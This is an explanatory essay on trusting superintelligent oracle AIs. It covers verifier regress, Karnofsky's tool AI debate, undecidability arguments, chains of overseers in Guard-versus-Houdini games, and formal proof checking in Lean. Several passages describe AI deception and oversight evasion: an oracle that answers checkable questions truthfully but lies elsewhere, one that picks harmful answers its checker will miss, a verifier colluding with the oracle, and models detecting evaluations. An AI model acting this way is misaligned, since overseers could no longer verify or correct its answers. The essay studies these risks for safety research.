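# Checking a superintelligent oracle: why a verifier moves the trust problem, and when several oracles help

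## What an oracle is, and why its answers are hard to trust

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. It does not run machines, trade or send messages on its own initiative, and people decide what to do with its answers. Most writing on oracles concerns superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as a system with more cognitive ability than a large organization of humans.

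A pocket calculator already counts as a narrow oracle with superhuman skill. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes oracles from "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which act in the world on their own to pursue long-range aims. Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), summarizes his point that each type could more or less emulate the others. Choosing an oracle over a genie therefore affects how people keep control of the AI, but does little to limit what it could ultimately bring about.

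An oracle is attractive because a human decides whether to act on its answers. This protects people only to the extent that the human can tell a good answer from a bad one, and humans cannot do that for most of the questions that would justify building a superintelligence.

A planning oracle proposes actions and predicts their consequences, and a human decides whether to take them. A verifier is any person, program or AI that decides whether to accept an oracle's answer. The verifier may itself need checking. A specification is the statement, objective or training signal that defines what counts as a correct answer. It can be precise, such as "a proof of this theorem from these axioms", or vague, such as several million human ratings of earlier answers. In either case, it may differ from what people want.

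### Karnofsky's "Google Maps" design

The best-known attempt to describe a planning oracle came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking him to assess it for funding. The institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are compatible with human ones. Karnofsky debated the oracle design by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and major donor to the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), then made his case publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (Karnofsky, 2012).

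His model was route-planning software. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. The software does not drive the car. Karnofsky's emails contain a few lines of code that extend the idea to any goal at all:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
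3. Score each predicted outcome, and keep the action with the highest score so far.
4. Report the winning action, with its predicted consequences.

Let *A* be the set of actions, *D* the data, *f* the prediction function and *U* the utility function. The program finds the action *a*\* in *A* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), then displays *a*\* with *f*(*a*\*, *D*). The program's report would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought that building *U* required only a human-level understanding of what the speaker wants. Only *f* had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he pictured it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware.

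As Karnofsky used the words, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would do best, but the agent then executes the action while the tool summarizes the calculation. The argument for the tool's safety rests on this difference. The tool isn't instructed to maximize anything through its summary, so he expected it to misread a question now and then but saw no reason to expect "intentional trickery or manipulation". In the emails, he still called it enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user.

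Tallinn worried that, because the system was generally intelligent by definition, its prediction function had become "a rug" that hid every potential problem. For instance, he asked what would guarantee that the effort to answer a very hard question had no side effects. He also pointed out that a short loop could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for data to send to the internet that would lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that people weigh up actions without performing them, and that a formula from data to predictions does not act on the world. They did not reach agreement. Tallinn gave less than a 10% probability to the combined claim that the first general AI would take this form, have no side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AI.

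### What the design leaves unexplained

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) had already responded to a simpler version of the proposal, an AI that "just" answers questions and so supposedly needs no goals. He argued that such a system must still choose what to learn, which lines of thought to pursue and which of countless possible answers to return, and that all of this is optimization towards a target, whatever one calls it. In his objection on tools and agents, Karnofsky called this argument vague. The criticism is partly fair, because Google Maps also optimizes and people don't generally fear it.

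Yudkowsky (2012) responded more specifically to the 2012 design in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He counted four "magical" components in it, his term for parts whose workings nobody has yet described: the comprehension of the user's goals, the model of the world, the planner, and the function that explains the result to the user.

The planner's code loops over all possible actions, which no real program can do. For example, a protein chain of only 100 amino acids, drawn from the usual 20 kinds, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. A working planner has to search by shortcuts, so even with a perfect utility function *U*, the plan it finds depends partly on which plans the shortcuts make easy to find.

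A different difficulty is that people may not be able to interpret the world model. This came up when Karnofsky restated his proposal in terms of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. His procedure was to print the plan, question the program about the plan's effects, adjust the program if anything looked destructive, and repeat. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts by summing over a vast set of programs whose only common feature is that they output predicted sense data. One might represent the world as atoms, another in a way no human has thought of. The calculation has no part labelled "patient" or "side effect" that could be printed. Karnofsky answered that he wouldn't understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but its interface still serves him well. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too easy a case and offered instead the winning entry for the Netflix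 Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. That entry blended 107 algorithms, and its predictions would be much harder to explain.

Even if the user states their goals perfectly at the start, an oracle still has to judge what the user cares about when it decides what to report. Every action has more effects than anyone could list, so a user who asks what an action will do is asking about the effects that matter to them. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program without the information that music matters has no reason to describe the plans differently. Grace makes a related point about AIs that preview their actions. A preview helps when the AI can identify a feature of the future that might bother people but is unsure whether it would. If the AI is wrong about people's values and has no sign of where,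 it cannot direct their attention to the right detail.

The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation for it was a tree of billions of positions. If plans were also required to be understandable, the program would be choosing explanations for their effect on a reader, which is the kind of selection that Karnofsky's last step was meant to leave out.

Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" describes in English a program nobody had specified, and that specifying it would involve the same hard problems as Friendly AI. None of this proves that a planning oracle is impossible or that it would deceive anyone, and he did not claim it did. But his argument was stronger than Karnofsky's on whether a user could check the suggestions, because Karnofsky's procedure needs a human who can examine the output and recognize when it is destructive.

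### The protein

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an example in which doctors ask a planning oracle for a cure for a cancer. The oracle returns a sequence of amino acids, along with predictions that the chain will fold into a certain shape, that the shape will bind to tumour cells and kill them, that healthy tissue will tolerate it, and that most patients will recover. The doctors can read the whole answer, but no human can confirm it by reading.

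Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that people could not even verify how the protein would fold. Software has since made the folding far easier to check, but whether the protein cures anyone depends on what it does in a living body over months and years, and the doctors have to rely on the oracle's claims about those effects.

### Four ways the answer can be bad

Suppose the doctors accept the answer and it turns out badly. Any of four things could have gone wrong, and a check that catches one can miss another.

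The oracle may have made an isolated mistake. Its model of the body may be good in general but wrong about how the immune system reacts to this one molecule. That mistake would not be dishonest in the sense used by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose an oracle, the Scientist AI, that estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed set of data and prior assumptions. By "honest" they mean that the estimates are calibrated and also non-strategic, which means that the effects of giving an answer don't influence the answer. Their safety argument explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

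Isolated mistakes matter more for a planning oracle than its average accuracy suggests, because choosing the action with the best predicted outcome favours actions the oracle overrates. If 1,000 candidate proteins are all worthless, and a predictor's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one unit of benefit, the average prediction will be zero. But the highest of the thousand predictions will on average be about 3.2 units, and the doctors will be told about that protein. A fresh test of it, with errors unrelated to the predictor's, would give zero on average and expose the mistake.

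Some of an oracle's mistakes come from its specification or training, and asking again will only reproduce them. For example, the builders may have defined a cure as five-year survival without the tumour. A protein that meets this definition but leaves every patient infertile would score perfectly, and a report organized around survival would not cover fertility. A laboratory test designed around the same definition would also miss the problem. To catch it, somebody has to measure or ask about something the specification left out. The training data may also be misleading, for instance if most of the trials in it came from journals that rarely publish failures. For Bengio and colleagues, the target of training is the best estimate given the data and the prior assumptions. More computing power brings the predictor closer to that target, but the target itself may be wrong. They also raise the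 possibility that someone engineers the data or the assumptions so that the target leads to harm.

A prediction can also be bad because it changes the outcome it predicts. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply retells an example from an online commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. In the protein case, the oracle might predict that patients who do not get the protein will die within the year, and they might then die because the hospital stops their other treatment in response. Comparing the prediction with the result would not reveal the problem, since the prediction came true. We would have to compare the result with what would have happened if the oracle had given a different answer, or none.

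Finally, the answer may be a deliberate lie, meaning that the system departs from its own best estimate because of what the answer will bring about. This doesn't require anything like human malice. For example, the system might internally rate the protein as dangerous but report it as safe because that report leads to an outcome its training has favoured. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect this, and he was right about software like Google Maps. But his argument assumed that programmers write the calculation and the report as separate steps. In a large language model, a single trained network does both, and nobody wrote the reporting step by hand. Bengio and colleagues point out that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them, which favours answers that influence people over answers that simply inform them. They also cite mounting evidence of deceptive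 behaviour in existing models, which can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it.

Because of that last ability, checks that find mistakes work poorly for finding lies. An isolated mistake is as likely to occur on a question the doctors can check as on a similar one they cannot, so a sample of checked answers gives a fair estimate of the error rate. But a lying oracle could answer every checkable question correctly and still lie about the protein.

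## Why a system that checks the oracle needs checking too

Doctors who cannot judge the protein themselves could give the oracle's answer to a second AI and ask whether the protein is safe. They would then have to decide whether to believe the second AI. If they could check its verdict unaided, they could probably have checked the oracle's answer too. A third AI could check the second, and a fourth could check the third. This is the verifier regress, in which each verifier that people must trust needs another verifier. Every real arrangement stops somewhere, and the parts that nothing else checks form its trusted base.

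How serious the regress is depends on what a verifier needs in order to do its job.

### What a verifier needs

First, the verifier must be competent. Suppose the oracle predicts that healthy tissue will tolerate a new protein. To catch a mistake in that prediction, the verifier has to independently work out how the tissue will react or find the faulty step in the oracle's reasoning. Because the protein is new, either task requires nearly as much knowledge of biology as the oracle has.

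A verifier need not be more capable than the oracle it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports experiments in which one language model flags another's wrong answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, a much stronger checker did no better than a peer, and pairs of same-sized models from different families did best. A stronger checker did help on TriviaQA, where a model has to recall facts without answer options. The correlation between the checker's lead in capability and its success at detecting errors was 0.63 on TriviaQA and an insignificant 0.12 on MMLU. So a checker can be useful because it has different knowledge from the model it checks. But the peers in these experiments were also language models, as opaque as the ones they checked, so using a peer as the verifier still leaves the problem of whether to trust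 it.

Checking an answer sometimes takes far less competence than finding it. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky notes that computer scientists needed about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Anyone can check a proposed solution by turning the cube. The regress argument fails for answers this easy to check, including formal proofs, but the protein isn't one of them.

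A verifier also needs a correct idea of which consequences matter. Even if it understands the biology, it will approve the protein that leaves every patient infertile if it shares the oracle's definition of a cure. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) makes a similar argument about summaries. An efficient plan from a superintelligent planner would be a long list of technical steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, so the user would depend on a summary to understand the plan's overall effect. Suppose the planner counts a summary as good if people in the future would agree that it was good. A plan to lobotomize everyone, summarized as "cure all humans", might then rank first, depending on how the program defines agreement. Armstrong concluded that the criteria for a good summary take on the role that the friendly utility function has in an agent.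 A verifier's criteria for accepting an answer have the same role.

People also can't easily develop those criteria by comparing sample summaries and picking the better ones, because they don't know what is being summarized. Armstrong allowed that developers could train the system on toy problems and spot-check the results, but he did not think this gave much security. Giving the verifier a list of disasters to check for would be easier than giving it a full account of what people value, because the list is shorter. However, the list helps most with disasters somebody has thought of, and the verifier would miss the infertility if nobody had listed it.

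Finally, the verifier has to report what it finds. A verifier trained on human ratings of its verdicts could learn to please the raters, just as the oracle could. From the outside, a verifier that detects the infertility and approves the protein anyway looks the same as an honest one that finds nothing wrong.

People were unsure whether the oracle was competent, had a correct idea of what matters and was disposed to report it. If the doctors had good evidence that the verifier met all three conditions, and it could design proteins, they could ask it for the cure and do without the oracle.

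### Interpreters, summarizers and auditors

Versions of this argument appeared soon after people began to discuss oracles in detail. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on how to control an oracle, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom considered a separate "interpreter" AI that would turn the oracle's calculations into words. They concluded that it would not improve security. The interpreter would have to understand both the calculations and the people reading the words, and a mistake or lie by the interpreter would do as much damage as one by the oracle.

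In an online discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, a commenter raised the same difficulty about his tool, which was supposed to be safe because it would show its working and offer alternatives. The commenter argued that explaining a plan's consequences might mean describing a world very unlike the present one in terms people could follow, which would take a highly intelligent program. That program would not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it would presumably not offer alternative summaries or explain how it had chosen the ones it gave. Providing those too would require another program of the same kind.

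In another forum exchange, one participant proposed an independent "auditor". The oracle's architecture would log all its reasoning, and software outside the oracle's control would summarize the logs and answer questions about them at any level of detail. The proposer thought this software might not need to be very intelligent. A critic imagined asking such an oracle for a microbe that makes healthy bacon. The logs might look like an honest search for bacon and still lead to a dangerous organism, for reasons that only a superintelligence could spot. If the auditor were clever enough to spot them, the critic would wonder whether it was cooperating with the oracle.

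The auditor's defenders answered that planning a deception takes extra computation, which should show up in electricity use and heat, and that the planning would itself appear in the logs. They also suggested running several auditors that worked in different ways. These replies have merit, since measuring electricity requires no competence in biology. But to use the reading, somebody has to know how much electricity an honest search would have taken, and nobody knows that for a question that has never been answered. A complete log of a neural network's calculation consists of billions of numbers, which the interpreter would again have to turn into statements about bacon.

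### How much an unproven verifier adds

The conclusion about the interpreter is the strong claim that a verifier adds nothing if people have no independent reason to trust it. A weaker claim is that a verifier adds only as much as people know about it. A simple example shows how the two claims differ.

Suppose that an oracle gives 10 harmful answers in every 100. A second AI checks them. If the checker is sound, meaning that it works as its builders intended, it catches nine harmful answers in ten. If it is unsound, it catches none. The builders have tested it and think it is sound with probability 0.8. Provided that its soundness has nothing to do with the oracle's errors, the expected number of harmful answers that pass is

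0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8.

If the strong claim were true, this number would be 10. The claim is wrong in this case, because an unproven checker has removed almost three quarters of the harm.

Now suppose that one flaw causes both the oracle's harmful answers and the checker's unsoundness. For instance, both may have learned biology from the same misleading trials. Then all 10 harmful answers pass, even though the checker can still be sound with probability 0.8, as the builders thought. If the flaw is present one time in five, the oracle might give 50 harmful answers in 100 when the flaw is present and none when it is absent. The average is still 10, but the checker works only when there is nothing to catch. By testing the checker alone, the builders could learn the figure of 0.8, but not whether its failures share a cause with the oracle's.

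In the independent case, if the oracle gives *h* harmful answers, the checker is sound with probability *s*, and a sound checker catches a fraction *c* of harmful answers, then *h*(1 − *sc*) of them pass on average. With *h* = 10, *s* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9, that is 2.8 harmful answers. Raising the catch rate to 1 reduces this to 2.0, while raising the probability of soundness to 0.95 instead reduces it to 1.45. The builders would do better here to learn more about the checker they have than to perfect its catch rate.

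Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have worked on the same problem for decades. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) start from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so regulators required only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might credibly argue it has no design faults.

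Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby proved that both fail together with probability at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. They assumed, pessimistically, that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. If the complex system fails on one demand in a thousand and the simple system has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. The probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of the simple system as a whole, so once both probabilities are known, learning that the simple system has a fault doesn't change the probability that the complex one fails on a given demand. The failure probabilities of two complex systems can't be multiplied this way, because a demand that defeats one is more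 likely to be hard, and so to defeat the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" second system in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*.

This is the weak claim in mathematical form, since the protection depends on *p*<sub>B</sub>, which describes what assessors know about the checker. Littlewood and Rushby also allowed for a fault common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what safety requires. If assessors give that a probability *C*, the bound becomes

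*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

They suggested 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and conservative value of *C* for systems like Sizewell's, which share almost no mechanism and have top-level requirements that engineers have analysed in great detail. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate *C* for an oracle and an AI verifier trained on much the same data to satisfy much the same specification, and for that pair *C* could easily be the largest term.

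Neither calculation covers an oracle that chooses its harmful answers with the checker in mind. A sound checker in the example misses one harmful answer in ten. If an oracle could predict which ones the checker would miss, it could give only those, and a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would not show how often the checker catches that oracle's harmful answers.

### Yampolskiy's verifier theory

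In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, built a general theory around the regress. Mathematicians have long studied proofs as objects in their own right but have largely ignored whatever checks them. Yampolskiy proposed that they study the verifier in the same way, whether it is a person, a research community, a program or a hypothetical superintelligence.

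Yampolskiy's argument starts with mathematics, where a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever checks it. Human checkers are unreliable, and he cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. Software is better at checking long proofs, but it has bugs, so somebody must verify the checking program, and then whatever verified that. A program that verifies itself does not end the chain, because an error could make it wrongly certify its own correctness. In practice the chain usually ends with a human being, whose internal workings nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that no proof is ever guaranteed to be correct, and that more checking only raises the probability that it is.

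Yampolskiy then extends the conclusion to AI, arguing that an AI can serve as a verifier, that verifiers are unverifiable because of the regress, and that AI is therefore unverifiable. The regress rules out certainty for pocket calculators just as much as for superintelligent oracles, but it gives no reason to think that the doubt about any particular verifier is large. Yampolskiy himself accepts that probabilistic checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

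More layers of checking can reduce the risk in the earlier example. Suppose a second AI, also sound with probability 0.8, examines the checker before anyone uses it. A sound examiner approves only sound checkers, and an unsound one approves anything. If the builders replace every checker that fails, they end up with an unsound one only if both the examiner and the first checker it sees are unsound. The probability of this is 4%, and the expected number of harmful answers that pass drops from 2.8 to about 1.4. If a third AI examines the examiner in the same way, the number drops to about 1.1. With more layers it quickly approaches 1, which is what even a sound checker lets through, so an endless regress can converge.

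Adding layers works this well only if each layer's soundness is independent of the others. If there is a 5% chance that every layer shares a flaw, at least 1.45 harmful answers get through on average, however many layers the builders add. Another verifier provides the added assurance Yampolskiy describes only if it has some chance of catching what the previous ones missed.

### The argument from undecidability

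Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no hierarchy of AIs supervising AIs can unconditionally guarantee safety, because any supervisor capable enough for the job is subject to the same mathematical barrier as the system it supervises.

The barrier is Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953. Take any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as "never outputs a dangerous instruction". The theorem states that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always correctly answer whether it has the property. The proof turns a supposed safety checker into something impossible:

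1. Take any program *X* and any input *w*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *X* on *w*, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like some program known to be safe.
3. If *X* eventually stops, the new program computes what the safe program computes. If *X* runs for ever, the new program never outputs anything.
4. Suppose that a program with no output counts as lacking the property. (If it counts as having it, use a known unsafe program in step 2 instead.) A checker that could always tell whether the new program has the property could then always tell whether *X* stops on *w*.

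Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Even if a system is safe now, no general algorithm can determine whether it will still be safe after its next change, if the process of change would make at least some safe programs unsafe. He then argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises can observe only a limited part of its behaviour, and there is always some possible system that behaves well within that part and badly outside it. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem must be a general AI too. It will also rewrite itself, so nobody can certify that it will go on supervising correctly. Adding more layers of supervision still leaves the top supervisor uncertified.

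Rice's theorem doesn't support so general a conclusion, because it only rules out a procedure that works for every program. People may still be able to prove things about one program. For example, anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is to print a zero can see that it will never print anything else. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable in principle by exhaustive search, but replies that the search may be hopelessly long. His example is chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. That number is a serious practical obstacle to exhaustive search, but some properties of chess can be proved without searching the positions. A bishop moves only diagonally, so it always stays on squares of the colour it started on.

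The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes declines to answer. It rules out a checker that is always right and always gives a verdict, but a checker can still certify some safe programs, never certify an unsafe one, and otherwise return "don't know". Many compilers work this way, refusing any program they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run without trouble. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses checkers that reject correct evidence, arguing that they either approve nothing or turn away safe systems, and so add no trust. Turning away safe systems makes a checker less useful, but its approvals are no less trustworthy. Doctors who lose some good proteins this way can still rely on the ones that pass. He describes the same tradeoff when he discusses programs that carry a proof of their safety, where the verifier stays fast but the AI has to forgo safe actions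 whose proofs are too complex.

His result is strongest for verifiers that see only a finite sample of behaviour. For any such verifier that approves whatever looks correct within its sample, he constructs a system that passes every inspection and is unsafe throughout. The lying oracle that answers every checkable question correctly is a system of this kind. Allowing the verifier to decline to answer doesn't help unless it never approves anything, because a finite record of good behaviour is always compatible with bad behaviour elsewhere. The construction doesn't apply to a verifier that examines the program itself or has a proof about it.

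The tower of supervisors depends on two further assumptions. The first is that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself. Its builders could instead freeze a supervisor while it is in use and test any new version before switching over. Gumbau Mezquita discusses an arrangement of this kind and objects that it takes time and that nothing guarantees the re-testing. The second assumption is that the tower has to certify how each system behaves on all possible inputs, forever. The doctors only need to know about one protein, and an oracle that is unsafe in general can still give an answer that somebody can check.

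He acknowledges that whether a real system ever falls into the gap he describes is an empirical question, which no universal theorem can settle. The obstacles to a proof about the protein are more mundane. Nobody has a formal specification of "safe for patients" or a complete model of the body to prove it in. These obstacles are part of the original argument about competence and what matters, which needs no theorem about computability.

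### Chains of progressively stronger overseers

If the gap between people and a superintelligent oracle is too wide for one verifier, people might cross it in smaller steps. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* sketched a scheme in which humans monitor one AI, which monitors a more powerful one, and so on. Several research programmes now take this stepwise approach, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes two of them. In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that one reliable system can help to produce the next. In iterated distillation and amplification, a human breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs to solve. Training then builds the combined skill back into the AIs, and the process repeats. The result is supposed to be safe because everything the stronger AI can do comes from human supervision.

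Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on such chains. They model each link as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

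1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

A player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. Skill in a particular game differs from general ability. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. They assumed that skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. Programs that 14 language models wrote for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

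They then had models play four games that resemble oversight. The last column below gives their estimate of how often a chain of overseers with the best number of links would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
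| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

At this gap, oversight in debate adds almost nothing to chance. Its estimated success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest of the four games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other three games, random play almost never succeeds, so the rates of around 10% do reflect some skill.

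Engels and colleagues extend their analysis from single games to a chain by dividing the total gap into *n* equal steps. The first Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted Guard for the next. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for the links. Shorter steps make each link safer but add more links that can fail.

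Their formula shows when adding steps helps. Suppose that general ability raises skill equally in both roles, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and that the target is 800 points above the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps, each contest is even and the chain succeeds 25% of the time. Four steps raise this to 33%, and a fifth lowers it slightly. If the Guard had no advantage over an equally able Houdini, a single step would succeed 1% of the time and more steps would only reduce that. A chain can therefore only extend an advantage that overseers already have, which makes the design of the game as important as the number of steps. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which growing ability helps the overseer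 more than its opponent.

There are several reasons not to take the percentages literally. The researchers never ran a chain of overseers. They measured single contests and calculated the rest, assuming that a failure at one link doesn't make failure at the next more likely. A flaw passed on from each overseer to its successor would break that assumption. The 14 models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o available in early 2025, span only 274 Arena points, so any result for a 400-point gap is extrapolated. All of them are far behind current systems. They also deceived because a prompt told them to, and a model trained to deceive might do it better.

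A more basic difficulty is that, when a Guard wins, the calculation treats the defeated Houdini's level as safely supervised and lets a model at that level become the next Guard. But finding a hidden fault in a program shows that its author is untrustworthy. Somebody still has to produce a trustworthy model of the same ability before the chain can continue, and the games did not test whether anyone can.

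Even a reliable chain would have to keep working. Engels and colleagues point out that if people repeat the oversight at regular intervals, and any failure means losing control permanently, the chance of keeping control shrinks exponentially. With a 1% risk of failure each round, the chance falls to about half after 69 rounds.

It remains unclear whether more capable systems are better at fooling their overseers or just more capable in general. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often produced hidden faults that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. *FormalJudge* (2026), by contrast, found that language-model judges became markedly less accurate as the agents grew, because larger agents fabricated more convincing files and reasoning. Its experiments used four Qwen-2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both agents and judges in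 all 16 combinations, with 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. Smaller judges did worse than larger ones. The advantage of a method that used formal verification grew with agent size, which suggests that a different kind of checker may help more than a larger one of the same kind.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead offers a protocol, with formal guarantees, for overseeing an AI while it acts. It combines methods that make an agent cautious about its effects with conformal techniques, which are statistical methods that use past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the past ones in the relevant respects. An oracle that lies only where nobody can check would break that requirement.

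## Answers that something simpler than the oracle can check

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He later said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check them with one long multiplication. Édouard Lucas had already shown in 1876 that the number is not prime, but his method did not produce a factor, so checking his result meant repeating a much longer calculation.

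Cole's factors are a certificate, meaning extra material that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. If a superintelligent oracle had produced the same factors, multiplying them would be just as convincing, because people's reasons for trusting arithmetic don't depend on the oracle. The verifier regress can stop at a trusted base like arithmetic. People make mistakes in long multiplications, so the base isn't infallible, but it is small and they understand it independently of the system they are checking.

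### Formal proofs

For most of mathematics, the certificate is a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes this as a proof that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. Lean, the system Hales discusses, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. An oracle could use it as follows:

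1. Somebody writes the statement to be proved in Lean's formal language.
2. The oracle supplies a proof term, a complete record of the argument in which every step rests on an axiom, a definition or an earlier result.
3. A small program called the kernel goes through the record and confirms that each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. One such rule allows the step from "*A*" and "*A* implies *B*" to "*B*".
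4. The kernel confirms that the argument ends in exactly the statement from step 1. If anything fails, it rejects the proof.

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel can check a proof without information about how the oracle found it or why it works. Being persuasive doesn't help a deceptive oracle here, because the kernel only applies rules.

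The idea of using theorem provers to make oracles safer predates current AI systems. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treated computer algebra systems, which solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs return an answer without a proof, and some have known design flaws. Sarma and Hay worried that a larger AI might exploit such flaws to give answers that people would struggle to verify, and they recommended connecting the programs to theorem provers. At the time, writing a formal proof was often harder than doing the original mathematics. AI models now write formal proofs, some of them enormous. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the mathematician it asked to examine the code needed no insight into the proof to check it, but ran out of computer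 memory and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

### Mistakes in the kernel

The kernel is software, and in July 2026 a bug in it let through a false proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will eventually reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Another programmer, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

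Lean users can recheck a proof with a separately written kernel, such as nanoda. But a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had adapted that part of the code from it.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, saw the episode as evidence against rechecking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing huge proof records for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the spare has broken down too.

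Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specializing in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs rather than in a proof that anyone was relying on, so Paulson's claim about the historical record may still hold. But his claim looks too pessimistic as a prediction about what a second kernel can catch. The Collatz proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and a current copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

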